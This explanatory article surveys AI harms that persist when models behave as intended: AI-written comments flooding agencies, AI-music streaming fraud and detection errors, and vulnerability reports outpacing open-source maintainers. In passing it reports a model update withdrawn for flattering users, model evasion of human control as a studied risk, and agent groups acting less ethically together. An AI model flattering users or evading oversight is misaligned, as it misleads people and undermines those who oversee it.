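# Reducing the Social Effects of AI Outside the Model: Who Does What Among AI Companies, Platforms and Public Bodies

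## Harms that remain when the model behaves as intended

The social effects of artificial intelligence (AI) are the consequences of many people and organisations using AI systems at once. Some of these effects are harmful even when every system does what its user asked and nobody would object to any single output. Music streaming services, software projects, schools, news publishers, employers and people who turn to chatbots for company have all experienced such harms. An AI company can change a model's behaviour by training it further, but training does little about harm that comes from volume, prices or habit. Most of the work of reducing social effects therefore happens outside the model, in the rules of products and platforms, in law and public funding, and inside the institutions that have to cope with the effects.

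Three cases show how model failure and misuse differ from harms that remain when the model behaves as intended. In the first, a student asks a chatbot for help with an assignment and gets abuse in reply. Neither the student nor the company wanted that, so the model has failed, and the obvious repair is to retrain it. In the second, a teenager uses an app to turn a classmate's photograph into a sexual image. This is misuse, because the app does what the user wants and the user wants to humiliate someone. Jamie Bernardi's essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* lists such images of women and girls among the harms that high-school pupils already cause with open-source systems. In the third, a public agency invites comments on a proposed regulation and receives thousands written with AI, more than its staff can read. Each comment is civil, relevant and lawful, and the model would be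 worse if it refused to help citizens write to their government.

The pile of comments would still harm the flooded agency if every output were what the user asked for and acceptable on its own. This test, which is this reference's own and not from the literature, excludes the abuse of the student, because nobody requested those outputs, and the sexual images, because they are unacceptable in themselves. The Centre for Future Generations' *We have no Science of safe AI* summarises an expert consensus report that makes a roughly similar division, with separate categories for malfunctions, malicious use, and systemic risks such as labour-market disruption.

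The test also covers some harms that are not social effects. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes a small hacking group that meets an unfamiliar target and asks an AI system to explain the architecture, interpret logs and adapt some code. Each answer is permissible, but together they may make the break-in possible. That harm passes the test, but it is a crime by one group, and most people would call it misuse. An effect is social when it comes from many users, or from the way markets and institutions respond to them.

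Großmann also argues against inferring from a bad outcome that the model misbehaved. Negligence law judges an act by what the person could have known at the time, and Großmann thinks people should likewise decide beforehand what an AI system is supposed to do, then check whether it did it. Otherwise they can call almost any harm "unintended" afterwards and explain it as a failure of the model. Every social effect would then look like a task for the people who train models, even effects they cannot fix.

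### Whose goals, and at which level

Technical alignment is the research and training meant to make a model behave as its developers and users intend. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) divides the alignment problem by whose goals count. Direct alignment concerns whether an AI system accomplishes its operator's goals. Social alignment concerns its effects on larger groups or on society, including externalities, which are harms to people who had no part in the decision. In the comment case, the operator is a citizen who gets a well-argued letter with almost no effort or expense, while the agency's staff have more to read and everyone else in the queue waits longer.

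The two problems need different remedies. Better engineering can bring a system closer to its operator's goals, but social alignment problems typically arise from conflicts between individual and group interests, which engineering does not settle. Korinek and Balwit therefore look to governance to enforce existing norms on developers and operators, and to design new norms that apply directly to AI systems. Their distinction differs from the test above, since the app that makes sexual images also serves its operator at someone else's expense. The distinction also implies that an AI company can make a tool more obedient and capable, and so serve each user better, yet leave all of them worse off when they are competing for something scarce, such as an official's attention.

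Laura Weidinger and colleagues, in a 2023 paper on evaluating generative AI, sort harms into three layers according to where an evaluator has to look for them. The capability layer covers a system's outputs, examined on their own. The human interaction layer covers effects on the people who use the system, such as dependence on it. The systemic layer covers effects on institutions, the economy and society once use is widespread. A laboratory can find an abusive reply by testing the model, but finding a backlog at an agency requires studying the agency. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, summarise the complaint behind the scheme, which is that assessments of AI concentrate on technical components such as data quality and model architecture, although human and systemic factors also help to determine the risk.

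Engineers in older fields already look beyond the product when they assess safety. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that a safety assessment of a self-driving car considers road layout, speed limits and weather, whereas work on the most advanced AI models typically considers risks not specific to any one application, such as whether a model can evade human control or will explain how to make a bomb. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) draws on ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international standard that defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk. Risk arises from the interaction of the model, the organisations that deploy it and the people who use it, so a mechanism that controls only the model cannot show that the total risk is tolerable.

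Researchers disagree about how far to take this. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor state the strong version in the title of their 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*. Cullen O'Keefe replied with *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, which argues that some interventions belong in the model and others in the system or the setting, and that blanket statements don't help anyone choose between them. O'Keefe seems to be right. Retraining is plainly the remedy for a chatbot that abuses students, and restricting a model's access to dangerous tools can lower real-world risk, as *The Conscience Fallacy* grants.

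### From capability to harm, step by step

Choosing where to intervene requires knowing how harm comes about. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a chain of five steps from the development of an AI capability to its eventual impact, and places a type of intervention before each step. Its running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a fraudulent message tailored to one recipient.

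| Step | In the phishing example | What can interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company builds a model that can write convincing personal messages | Training the model to refuse harmful requests |
| Diffusion | The model becomes available to many users, criminals among them | Gradual release; removing customers who break the terms of service |
| Use | A criminal automates messages to a firm's employees | Avoidance: making staff names and contact details hard to find; a credible threat of punishment |
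| Initial harm | An employee falls for a message and the criminal gets into the firm's systems | Defence: anti-phishing training; warnings on suspect mail; very few people with access to sensitive files |
| Impact | The criminal sells an arms manufacturer's secrets to a foreign state | Remedy: misleading documents among the real ones; weaker incentives for knowledgeable staff to work for the buyer |

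Interventions before development and diffusion change what AI can do or who has it. The other three are adaptation, which means reducing the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. Punishment is in the "use" row, although courts impose it after the crime, because its main value is to deter future offenders.

Bernardi and colleagues think society will have to rely more on adaptation over time. The computing power to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that, and by 2024 researchers estimated that 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3 used. Governments cannot easily monitor so many developers. Small teams that have a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can cheaply remove its safeguards.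 Restrictions also limit good uses, since removing a model's knowledge of virology makes it less useful to medical students as well as terrorists.

These are mainly arguments about misuse. The case for adaptation is stronger for social effects, because there is no bad output for a safeguard to block. One of the paper's examples is close to this kind of harm. Institutions hand more and more decisions to AI because each finds it efficient, with no one intending harm, until people can no longer oversee the decisions that matter. But part of the framework fits social effects poorly. Avoidance means discouraging the harmful use, and an agency shouldn't discourage citizens from commenting. It can make comments harder to send or give less weight to their volume, but both choices would harm some people.

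According to Bernardi's essay, road deaths began to fall around 1970, even as the number of vehicles kept growing, because of seatbelts, airbags and crumple zones as well as speed limits, safety campaigns and changed attitudes to drink-driving. Reducing harm from AI will probably also require changes both to the technology and to the conditions in which people use it. Smoking is a less encouraging precedent, because society took decades to act after people widely understood the damage.

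Resilience, in the broad sense, is the ability of social systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms. Bernardi and colleagues use the word for the capacity to repeatedly assess risks, identify and evaluate possible responses, put some into practice and measure whether they work. Measurement may be the hardest part, because AI's contribution to a harm is often far more indirect than a cigarette's. They do not claim that any intervention they list is effective. The list helps people think of options, and choosing among them requires evidence from particular cases.

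### Friction, and the argument that safe models are not enough

*Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, extends the point from single harms to whole institutions. It defines sociopolitical risks as threats to a society's capacity to articulate its collective interests and realise them through accountable institutions. It describes an institution as a loop in which citizens send in demands, officials process them into decisions, and the institution reports back in a form that citizens can contest. AI increases the scale and speed of this traffic, and its opacity makes it harder to reconstruct how a decision was made. This can happen even when models are perfectly aligned. For example, the paper classes a million coherent and permissible submissions to one agency as a sociopolitical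 risk, whereas it treats a single toxic output as an alignment problem.

Writing a public comment, filing an appeal or requesting a record has always taken time, money or effort. This friction kept submissions to a number that human staff could read, though few people designed it as a filter. Now a single person can use AI to produce large numbers of distinct, plausible submissions with almost no effort or expense, and agencies often have a legal duty to process them. Each participant does best by sending more, to be sure of being noticed, but this slows the process for everyone.

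Agencies can defend themselves against machine-written submissions, but the defenses have drawbacks. If agencies use AI to sort submissions, sorting errors affect who gets heard. Detection software is less accurate when machine-written text has been lightly edited, and any threshold either rejects some real citizens or lets some machine-written submissions through. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect agencies under pressure to introduce more complicated forms or paid fast lanes, which would make submitting harder again and put the burden on the people least able to bear it.

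The evidence that AI is overwhelming public offices is uneven. The paper's best example of an overwhelmed office is Maricopa County, Arizona, where activists sent so many records requests after the 2020 US election that staff had to leave core election work to retrieve documents. The activists did not need AI to do this, so the case shows how easily an office can be overwhelmed but not how often AI has been the cause. The paper cites studies showing that language models can generate submissions on the necessary scale, but it does not count the agencies that have been overwhelmed.

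*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026), a longer working draft from the following month, gives a subtler example in which the volume of letters hardly matters. Suppose the agency checks everyone's identity, so that nobody can pose as a thousand people. Officials have long treated a fluent, well-structured letter as a rough sign that its writer knew and cared about the subject, because writing one took effort. Once everybody has an AI ghostwriter, good writing is no longer a sign of either. Officials can then misread the public even though every letter is genuine and admissible, and limiting the number of letters will not fix this.

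The working draft is also more careful than the conference paper about what training can do. Some effects, such as congestion in public offices, have nothing to do with the quality of alignment. Others come from alignment methods. Training a model to please its users can make it flatter them, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when it withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model, and training for safe, helpful answers narrows the range of ideas a model expresses. Better technical work would directly help with a third group. For example, auditors could more easily check decisions made with a model if its stated reasoning reliably matched its actual computation. If an effect passes the test above, then, removing faulty outputs will not be enough to prevent it, but alignment teams may still be able to help.

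Großmann generalises the argument by saying that alignment "does not compose". Good behaviour does not carry over from each system to a group of systems, or from the group to the institutions it deals with, so someone has to establish it separately at each level. In one experiment he cites, Shen and colleagues built organisations out of AI agents trained to follow the written principles of Anthropic's model Claude. The organisations met business goals more effectively than single agents did but scored worse on ethical criteria. In another, De Marzo and colleagues found that pressure to conform can drive a population of agents towards the opposite of the position each agent holds by default.

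He concedes that none of these studies shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The studies also concern groups of machines, so extending their findings to schools, courts or labour markets depends on reasoning and older cases. The best of those cases is predictive policing. Ensign and colleagues showed in 2018 that software that sends patrols wherever officers have recorded crime can generate more records there, and so more patrols, even when the records from each patrolled area are accurate. Großmann relies on the ICML paper for his point about lost friction, so the two works are not independent evidence for it.

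### Objections

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) describe AI as a normal technology whose effects reach the world through people and institutions, as those of electricity and the internet did. Großmann agrees, and adds that institutions change their behaviour in response to new capabilities and incentives, which can create new risks. If AI's effects depend on people and institutions, then they are the place to act, but it is unclear whether they will adjust in time without deliberate effort. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues consider the view that norms and markets will adapt, as they did after the printing press, and reply that AI may compress the adjustment from decades to years, though they offer little evidence for this. The history of road safety suggests a middle position, since society did adapt, but much of that change happened because campaigners and legislators pushed for it.

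Another reply is that developers could build agents that avoid harmful side effects. Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2020 that an agent should preserve the ability to carry out other tasks in future, so that it would not, for instance, damage its surroundings while pursuing a goal. Großmann accepts that this reduces side effects in controlled settings but doubts that it extends to open societies. A more basic difficulty is that an agent that files one comment has almost no side effect to avoid. The damage comes from the combined effect of many such comments, which no single agent observes, although the company serving all those agents might.

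Some alignment researchers would say that their field exists to prevent catastrophe, not every bad consequence of AI. Großmann answers that this assumes people can identify catastrophic risks in advance, even though small changes in a complex society can build on one another. That is a fair warning, but a field may still limit its scope, provided that somebody else takes responsibility for what lies outside it.

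The last objection is that the word "safety" now covers too much. Fearnley and Habli trace how the term, which in engineering meant freedom from unacceptable risk to health, property and the environment, has spread in discussions of AI to cover systemic injustice, human extinction and emotional wellbeing. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the concept now took in "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine the US workplace safety regulator also having to prevent discrimination and retain laid-off workers. Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the expansion is good overall. It encourages fuller assessments of risk, but it also makes benchmarks harder to define and lets companies pass off general improvements in capability as progress on safety.

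Tasioulas and Albergotti have a point, but it applies more to the label "safety failure" than to the harms themselves. An agency can be overwhelmed whether or not anyone calls that a safety problem. Their objection does show the problem with giving every harm to one profession. "Social effect" is a better name for these harms because it does not imply that the people who make models safe should be the ones to deal with them.

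### Four kinds of actor

Alignment teams at AI companies can change how a model behaves. They can train it to refuse a request, flatter less or express uncertainty, and test whether the training worked. They cannot control what happens to the output afterwards. For example, a model asked to write one polite letter to an agency cannot detect whether the agency has already received thousands of letters that day.

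Product policy teams, usually in the same companies, decide who may use a product, for what, and with which defaults and limits. They mostly act on what Bernardi and colleagues call diffusion, through gradual release and enforcement of the terms of service. They can also see how much one customer is producing, which no single conversation shows. A company can cap that output without changing the model, but a customer who reaches the cap may switch to a competitor or to a model that anyone can download.

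Platforms such as streaming services, search engines and social networks carry or rank what people make with AI, and some of their owners also develop models. A platform can require evidence that an account belongs to a human, label synthetic material, or decline to recommend it. Its policy can cover material from every model, which no single AI developer's policy can do, but it applies only on the platform's own service.

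Governance bodies are legislatures, regulators, courts, public institutes and international organisations. They can set rules, investigate, fund and penalise, and only they can bind companies that don't want to cooperate. Much of their attention has gone to the model, a criticism that *Beyond Safe Models* (Terren, 2025) makes of the European Union's AI Act. They also have to act on limited evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, notes that moving early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

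Taiwan's government has used its powers on platforms. According to the working draft by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, fake advertisements impersonating public figures were spreading on social media in 2024 when the government convened 447 randomly selected citizens in 44 online rooms. The citizens favoured making platforms liable for unsolicited deepfakes, labelling unsigned advertisements and slowing down services that did not comply. A law followed, and impersonation advertisements fell by 94% within a year. That figure compares the periods before and after, with no control group, and Audrey Tang, who co-wrote the draft, was Taiwan's digital minister when the assembly met. The advertisements were also misuse, so a regulator could say which ones were unacceptable. A social effect has no such item to identify, so the rule has to address quantity, price or the way an institution does its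 work.

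## AI-generated music on streaming services

Streaming services have had to act against AI-generated songs because the songs arrive in huge numbers and because of how the services pay musicians. An AI-generated song does no harm just by existing, and the person who asked for it presumably got what they wanted. The services have handled most of the response through their own policies, with some help from prosecutors.

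### How the royalty pool works

Streaming services generally do not pay a fixed price per play. The US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), an indictment for streaming fraud, describes the usual arrangement. A service sets aside a percentage of its revenue for recording artists and divides this pool according to each artist's share of all streams:

artist's pay = pool × artist's own streams ÷ all streams

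The pool does not grow when somebody plays more songs, so every extra stream takes a little money from everyone else paid from it, which rewards fake listening. In a 2017 email, Smith, a musician from North Carolina, estimated that one automated account, or bot, could play 636 songs a day and earn about half a cent for each. That comes to roughly $95 a month, far more than a subscription costs.

A fraudster needs a large catalogue as well as bots, because a billion plays are much harder to notice when spread over tens of thousands of songs than when they all go to one unknown song. Recording a catalogue that size used to take years of work, which AI has made unnecessary.

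Suppose a service divides a pool of $1,000,000 among one billion streams in a month. A musician with one million genuine streams earns $1,000. Suppose also that 2% of all streams (20 million) are of AI tracks and that 85% of those (17 million) are fraudulent. If the service removes the fraudulent streams, it divides the same pool among the remaining 983 million, and the musician earns about $1,017.

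The pool and the total are invented for illustration. The percentages come from figures the French streaming service Deezer has published about itself, and 85% is the top of its range. If AI tracks had 1% of streams, the musician would earn about $1,009 after the removal, and at 3% about $1,026. Also removing the three million genuine plays of AI tracks would add only about $3 more to the musician's earnings in the main example.

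At these levels, AI music costs a typical musician very little in royalties, and the number of AI uploads does not reliably indicate how much money musicians lose. The loss is too small for any one musician to notice or sue over, but it adds up to a good income for the person taking it. This is a reason for the streaming services, which can see the whole royalty pool, to deal with the problem. The calculation leaves out other possible harms, such as new musicians finding it harder to get noticed.

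### The prosecution of Michael Smith

Smith began in 2017 with human-made music, using a small catalogue of his own and then a music publicist's, but neither was big enough. In December 2018 he wrote to two associates that they needed to "get a TON of songs fast" to get around the services' anti-fraud policies. By then he had begun working with the chief executive of an AI music company, who eventually supplied hundreds of thousands of tracks. Smith gave them randomly generated titles and artist names, such as "Zygotic Washstands" and "Calm Baseball". At times he had as many as 10,000 active bot accounts, many on family plans to save money. In February 2024 he boasted of four billion streams and $12 million in royalties.

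Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and a federal judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison on 6 October (US Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). Prosecutors had wanted closer to four years (Cooke, *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, 2026). Smith also agreed to return $8 million. His was the first conviction of a streaming fraudster in the United States.

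Smith's lawyers argued that the scheme had little effect on artists and songwriters, which the prosecution disputed. Judging by the arithmetic, the effect on each artist was small, but the total was not. By the test in the previous section, this was misuse rather than a social effect, since deceiving the services was a crime whoever made the songs. The case also shows how slowly the law works. In 2018 a distributor, one of the companies that deliver musicians' recordings to streaming services, told Smith that it had received several reports of abuse, but he denied everything and carried on for years.

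### Deezer's figures and measures

Deezer has published more about AI music than its competitors. According to a company announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in October 2026, more than half of all deliveries on peak days. Those tracks accounted for 1–3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of their streams were fraudulent. A year earlier, Deezer (2025) reported 50,000 such tracks a day, which accounted for about 0.5% of streams, with up to 70% of those streams fraudulent.

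All these figures come from a company that has been selling its detector to the rest of the industry since January 2026, so it benefits if others think the problem is large. A figure given as "up to" is a maximum, not an average.

Deezer's first measure was a detector that has scanned incoming tracks since the beginning of 2025 for traces that AI generators leave in the audio. It covers the most popular generators, including Suno and Udio, and Deezer says it can add almost any other if it has examples of the output.

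Deezer began adding labels in June 2025 and has since put them on more than 14 million albums. The labels inform human listeners but don't affect bots, which account for most of the plays if the 85% figure is roughly right.

Deezer also keeps tracks it detects as AI-generated out of its automated recommendations and the playlists its staff compile. By August 2026, it had excluded more than 42 million tracks. Users can still search for these tracks and play them.

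The fourth measure, withholding royalties, deals with the fraud directly. Deezer pays nothing for streams it judges to be manipulated, whether a human or a machine made the music. An AI track that real people choose to play still earns royalties. Deezer has said that removing AI tracks or ending payment for them would need "careful consideration".

In October 2026, Deezer announced a filter, due before the end of the year, that will let users exclude AI tracks, albums and artists from search results. It leaves the choice to listeners, which suits a disagreement about taste better than a ban would.

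It is hard to say how well the package works. AI tracks' share of streams at least doubled in the year after the labels and exclusions began, but it might have risen faster without them. Withholding royalties has the clearest benefit, because each fraudulent stream that Deezer catches leaves more money for everyone else.

### Detection errors and the musicians who bear them

Every measure except the royalty rule depends on telling AI music from human music. In *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, Deezer researchers Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025) reported 99.8% accuracy on a test set but warned against relying on that figure, because a detector may fail on altered audio or on generators absent from its training data. Deezer's *Detect AI music* claims that the company's commercial detector wrongly flags fewer than one human track in 10,000. If about 80,000 human-made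 tracks arrive each day, that could mean up to eight false labels a day, or nearly 3,000 a year.

Detectors have done much worse in academic tests. *IncrementDET* (Du, Li and He, 2026) tested detectors on instrumental music from twelve generators, with each detector set to wrongly flag 5% of human-made tracks. The paper's own detector caught 57% of tracks from a generator it had not seen, while a leading alternative caught at most 27%. The tests did not include Deezer's product, and they gave each detector only five seconds of a track. But wrongly flagging 5% of human-made tracks would be unworkable on a large service, where it would mean thousands of false accusations a day.

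Detectors are also less reliable on tracks that have been altered in simple ways and on songs that mix human and AI-generated parts. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (2026) found that changing a track's speed sharply reduced the accuracy of existing detectors, though the paper's own model largely kept its accuracy. *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music* (2026) tested whether a detector could identify AI-generated vocals or accompaniment, and reported a significant number of false positives. The first paper recommends using detection scores to inform human reviewers rather than to trigger automatic penalties, and the second recommends giving artists a way to appeal.

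Some musicians have already had to defend their work against suspicions of AI use. In April 2026 the distributor TuneCore questioned whether the American metalcore band Zao, a customer for more than ten years, had used AI on a new record, according to 音乐先声's *当“疑似AI”成为原罪，音乐人如何自证清白？* (2026), a Chinese music-industry article. The band published its recording files to clear its name, and at first could not reach a person at the company. The Jamaica Gleaner's *AI false positive becoming more common in music* (2026) covers a similar complaint about TuneCore that autumn from the Jamaican dancehall veteran Papa Michigan, who responded with a video of the studio and the musicians who had played on the track.

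*False Positives from AI Detection Tools Threaten the Indie Musicians* (Boisvert, 2026) reports that detection tools wrongly flag electronic music most often, including tracks from the 1980s. The article covers third-party tools such as SubmitHub and ACRCloud, not Deezer's. The cases show that some musicians are harmed, but nobody seems to have counted how many.

Distributors also have legal reasons to be strict. TuneCore's parent company, Believe, announced in April that it would block music made with unlicensed generators, and even partial use of one may disqualify a song. In September, Universal Music sued another distributor, DistroKid, accusing it of spreading infringing recordings and low-quality AI content, which DistroKid denies. Such a distributor has more to lose from letting an AI song through, which could get it sued, than from blocking a human one, which would only upset a customer.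 A wrongly blocked musician loses far more than the $17 in the example above.

### Spotify, YouTube and Bandcamp

Other services have chosen different rules. Spotify introduced "AI Persona" badges for AI-generated artists in August 2026, Euronews reported in *Spotify moves to expose the AI-generated artists flooding its platform* (2026). For individual songs, it has relied on record companies to disclose AI use voluntarily and has not given listeners a filter, according to Wieduwilt in *BBC asks why Spotify still has no AI music filter*. Michigan Public's *AI-generated music is here to stay* (2025) listed YouTube among the companies already labelling AI content when Spotify was not.

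Bandcamp has gone furthest by banning AI-generated music. It is mainly a shop where fans buy recordings from artists, so it has no comparable royalty pool to protect, and the ban seems to be more about what kind of shop it wants to be. A ban also makes detection errors more serious, because a wrongly flagged musician loses a place to sell music and not just a recommendation.

Streaming services label AI-generated music inconsistently. In December 2026 the press obtained a major record company's report on how services label well-known AI acts. *Music streaming platforms failed to label AI-generated songs, leaked report shows* (Lee, 2026) states that songs by Sienna Rose and Enlly Blue lacked labels on Deezer, Tidal, Apple Music, Spotify and YouTube. *Leaked Label Report Exposes Unlabeled AI Music on Streamers* (Houghton, 2026) notes that some of the unlabelled tracks had millions of plays.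 Record companies compete with these acts, so they have an interest in the outcome. But the finding raises doubts about Deezer's labelling in particular, unless the songs contained enough human work to fall outside its "fully AI-generated" category.

### Whether labels change what people play

The case for labelling AI-generated music rests partly on a survey that Deezer commissioned from the polling company Ipsos. The survey was conducted online between 6 and 10 October 2025 among 9,000 adults aged 18 to 65 in eight countries, with quotas to match each national population. Respondents heard three tracks, two by AI and one by humans, and were asked which were fully AI-generated. Deezer reports that 97% failed to identify them correctly.

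That number is less dramatic than it sounds. If one wrong answer counted as failure, a person guessing at random on each of the three tracks would fail 87.5% of the time. The respondents did somewhat worse, perhaps because many assumed that humans had made all three. Three tracks are also too few to show how well people can recognise AI music in general. The result does suggest that many listeners need to be told when music is AI-generated.

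It is less clear how listeners would respond to being told that a track is AI-generated. In the same survey, 80% wanted clear labels on fully AI-generated music, and 40% of streaming users said they would skip such a track without listening, but 66% said they would listen at least once out of curiosity. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that in the following year's edition, 74% of streaming users believed their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Deezer checked the libraries of some 53,000 people who joined in October 2026 and found at least one such track in 57% of them. These people were not the survey's respondents, and one track is a low threshold, but many listeners are probably mistaken about what they play.

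None of this measures a label's effect on listening. Deezer introduced labels alongside other measures, so its totals cannot isolate their effect. A service could measure this by showing labels to a random half of its users and comparing how often each half skips or saves the same songs. Some AI acts have also found willing audiences. The Velvet Sundown had a million monthly listeners on Spotify before it revealed itself as a "synthetic music project", and DW mentions another virtual artist who signed a $3 million record deal.

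### What the generator companies could do

Record companies have mainly pressed AI music companies over copyright. Universal Music settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner Music settled its lawsuit against Suno the next month in return for a licensing deal, which *Assessing AI-generated music detection in real-world broadcast monitoring* (2026) cites. Like the payments some news publishers get from AI companies, a licence compensates the owners of existing work. It does not by itself protect the royalty pool, because a song from a licensed generator takes the same share per stream as any other.

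Limits on downloads matter more for that purpose, because a user who cannot download a song cannot easily upload it elsewhere. Under the two settlements, Udio stopped users from downloading their songs, and Suno agreed to reserve downloads for paying customers, with monthly caps for most of them.

A generator company also has information that a streaming service lacks. Smith's songs reached the services under thousands of invented names, but to his supplier he was a single customer with a contract for 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month. The supplier had no reason to object, since the contract paid it $2,000 a month or 15% of the streaming revenue, whichever was greater. A rule against such revenue-sharing deals, or a duty to ask what a bulk buyer wants the songs for, would have made the fraud harder without any change to the model.

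Generator companies could help with detection too. When Du and colleagues gave their detector just 25 tracks from a new generator, the share it caught rose from 57% to 93%. A company could give streaming services that many tracks before releasing each new generator, at almost no cost. It could also put an inaudible mark in every song, or keep a record of its output so that a distributor could check a disputed track before accusing a musician. None of this would cover generators that people run on their own computers, so the services would still need their own detectors and their checks for fake listening.

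## Software flaws found faster than maintainers can fix them

AI models now find software vulnerabilities in bulk, which puts a lot of work on the few people who repair them. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, for example, to steal data or take over a server. Finding these flaws improves security if somebody then repairs them. But much of the internet runs on open-source software, which anyone may use and change for free, and many of its maintainers are volunteers. AI companies decide how fast to look for flaws, but the repairs depend on people they do not employ.

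The number of software vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, but if that share holds as the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws will also double.

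Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, as Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*. Unlike Microsoft, few open-source projects can pay engineers to keep up.

### From report to installed repair

PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, shows how much work follows the discovery of a flaw. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes the early steps. A researcher reports the flaw through a private form, so that attackers do not learn of it before a fix exists. A team member tries to reproduce it, checks it against a written policy on what counts as a vulnerability, and rates its severity. A developer writes or reviews a patch. The project then releases a new version with a public advisory and a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in an international catalogue.

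People who find a flaw usually keep it private while the maintainer works on a fix, but only for a limited time. VulnCheck noted in a review that Anthropic's policy sets a 90-day deadline and gives 14 more days to a maintainer who is making progress.

After the release, somebody has to turn the new code into packages that people can install. In PHP's emergency last October, a volunteer, Ondřej Surý, did this, according to EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026). Then everyone who runs a server has to install the package. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending that day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had worked. Infosecurity Magazine reported the same month that Moody's estimates that organisations typically take three months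 to patch even flaws that attackers are exploiting.

PHP's security team consists of volunteers and developers paid by the PHP Foundation, a non-profit. Between 1 July and mid-October, the team published 15 vulnerabilities and closed 106 reports that were duplicates, could not be reproduced or did not describe a vulnerability. Daubois writes that ruling out a false report takes as long as confirming a real one. The team uses a restricted OpenAI security model to test claims and group reports with the same cause, but a person makes every decision.

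### The backlog rule

The number of reports waiting for a maintainer follows a simple rule:

new backlog = old backlog + reports − fixes

Suppose a project has 20 open reports, receives 10 a month and fixes 10 a month. The backlog stays at 20, and a new report waits about two months, comfortably inside a 90-day deadline. Now suppose AI triples the reports to 30 a month and helps the maintainers fix 12. After one month the backlog is 20 + 30 − 12 = 38, and a new report already waits more than three months. After six months the backlog is 128 and the wait is nearly 11 months. (For simplicity, the example counts a rejected report as a fix, since it takes up time and then leaves the queue.)

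Finding software flaws faster reduces the danger only if repair and installation also speed up. Otherwise, finding flaws can make people less safe, even though the flaws were already there. If a researcher finds a flaw with AI, an attacker with a similar model can probably find it too. Details can leak while a report waits, and a deadline may pass before the patch is ready. Serious reports are also harder to spot among trivial ones in a long queue.

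### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Instead of releasing its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to everyone, it gave access to organisations that would search important software for flaws. This release policy, called staged access, lets defenders use a capable model before the general public, and so before most attackers. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports about 50 initial partners. Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business joined, according to the Chinese technology article *Claude狂挖3.8万个漏洞，竟然管挖不管埋？* (量子位, 2026). Anthropic promised $100 million in model credits and $4 million in donations for open-source security.

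Anthropic widened access in June. In August it added $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers, SecurityWeek reported. In October it merged Glasswing with its scheme for vetting security professionals and created three tiers of access (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

Partners with their own engineers seem to have put the model to use quickly. In a progress report, Anthropic said that a Palo Alto Networks release had more than five times the usual number of patches and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Outsiders cannot easily check such results because companies often fix their own products without announcing each flaw.

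Anthropic has also scanned open-source projects itself, and these results are easier to follow because it publishes running totals. A post in Openwall's mailing-list archive (2026) records the totals for 22 May, and Anthropic's dashboard (2026) gives those for 2 November.

| | 22 May | 2 November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | +3,491 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | +532 |
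| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 | +2,959 |

Anthropic was sending roughly 650 reports a month while maintainers patched about 100, and the unpatched total tripled. At that patching rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if no new reports came in. The backlog overstates the number of real flaws, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check. Anthropic warns that these reports may include false positives, but maintainers still have to read them.

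Critics usually cite a lower number of repairs than the dashboard's 629. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains that the 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic, and that only 217 of these have the status "fixed" in the ledger. The larger number measures repairs better, but it is still only 12% of the reports.

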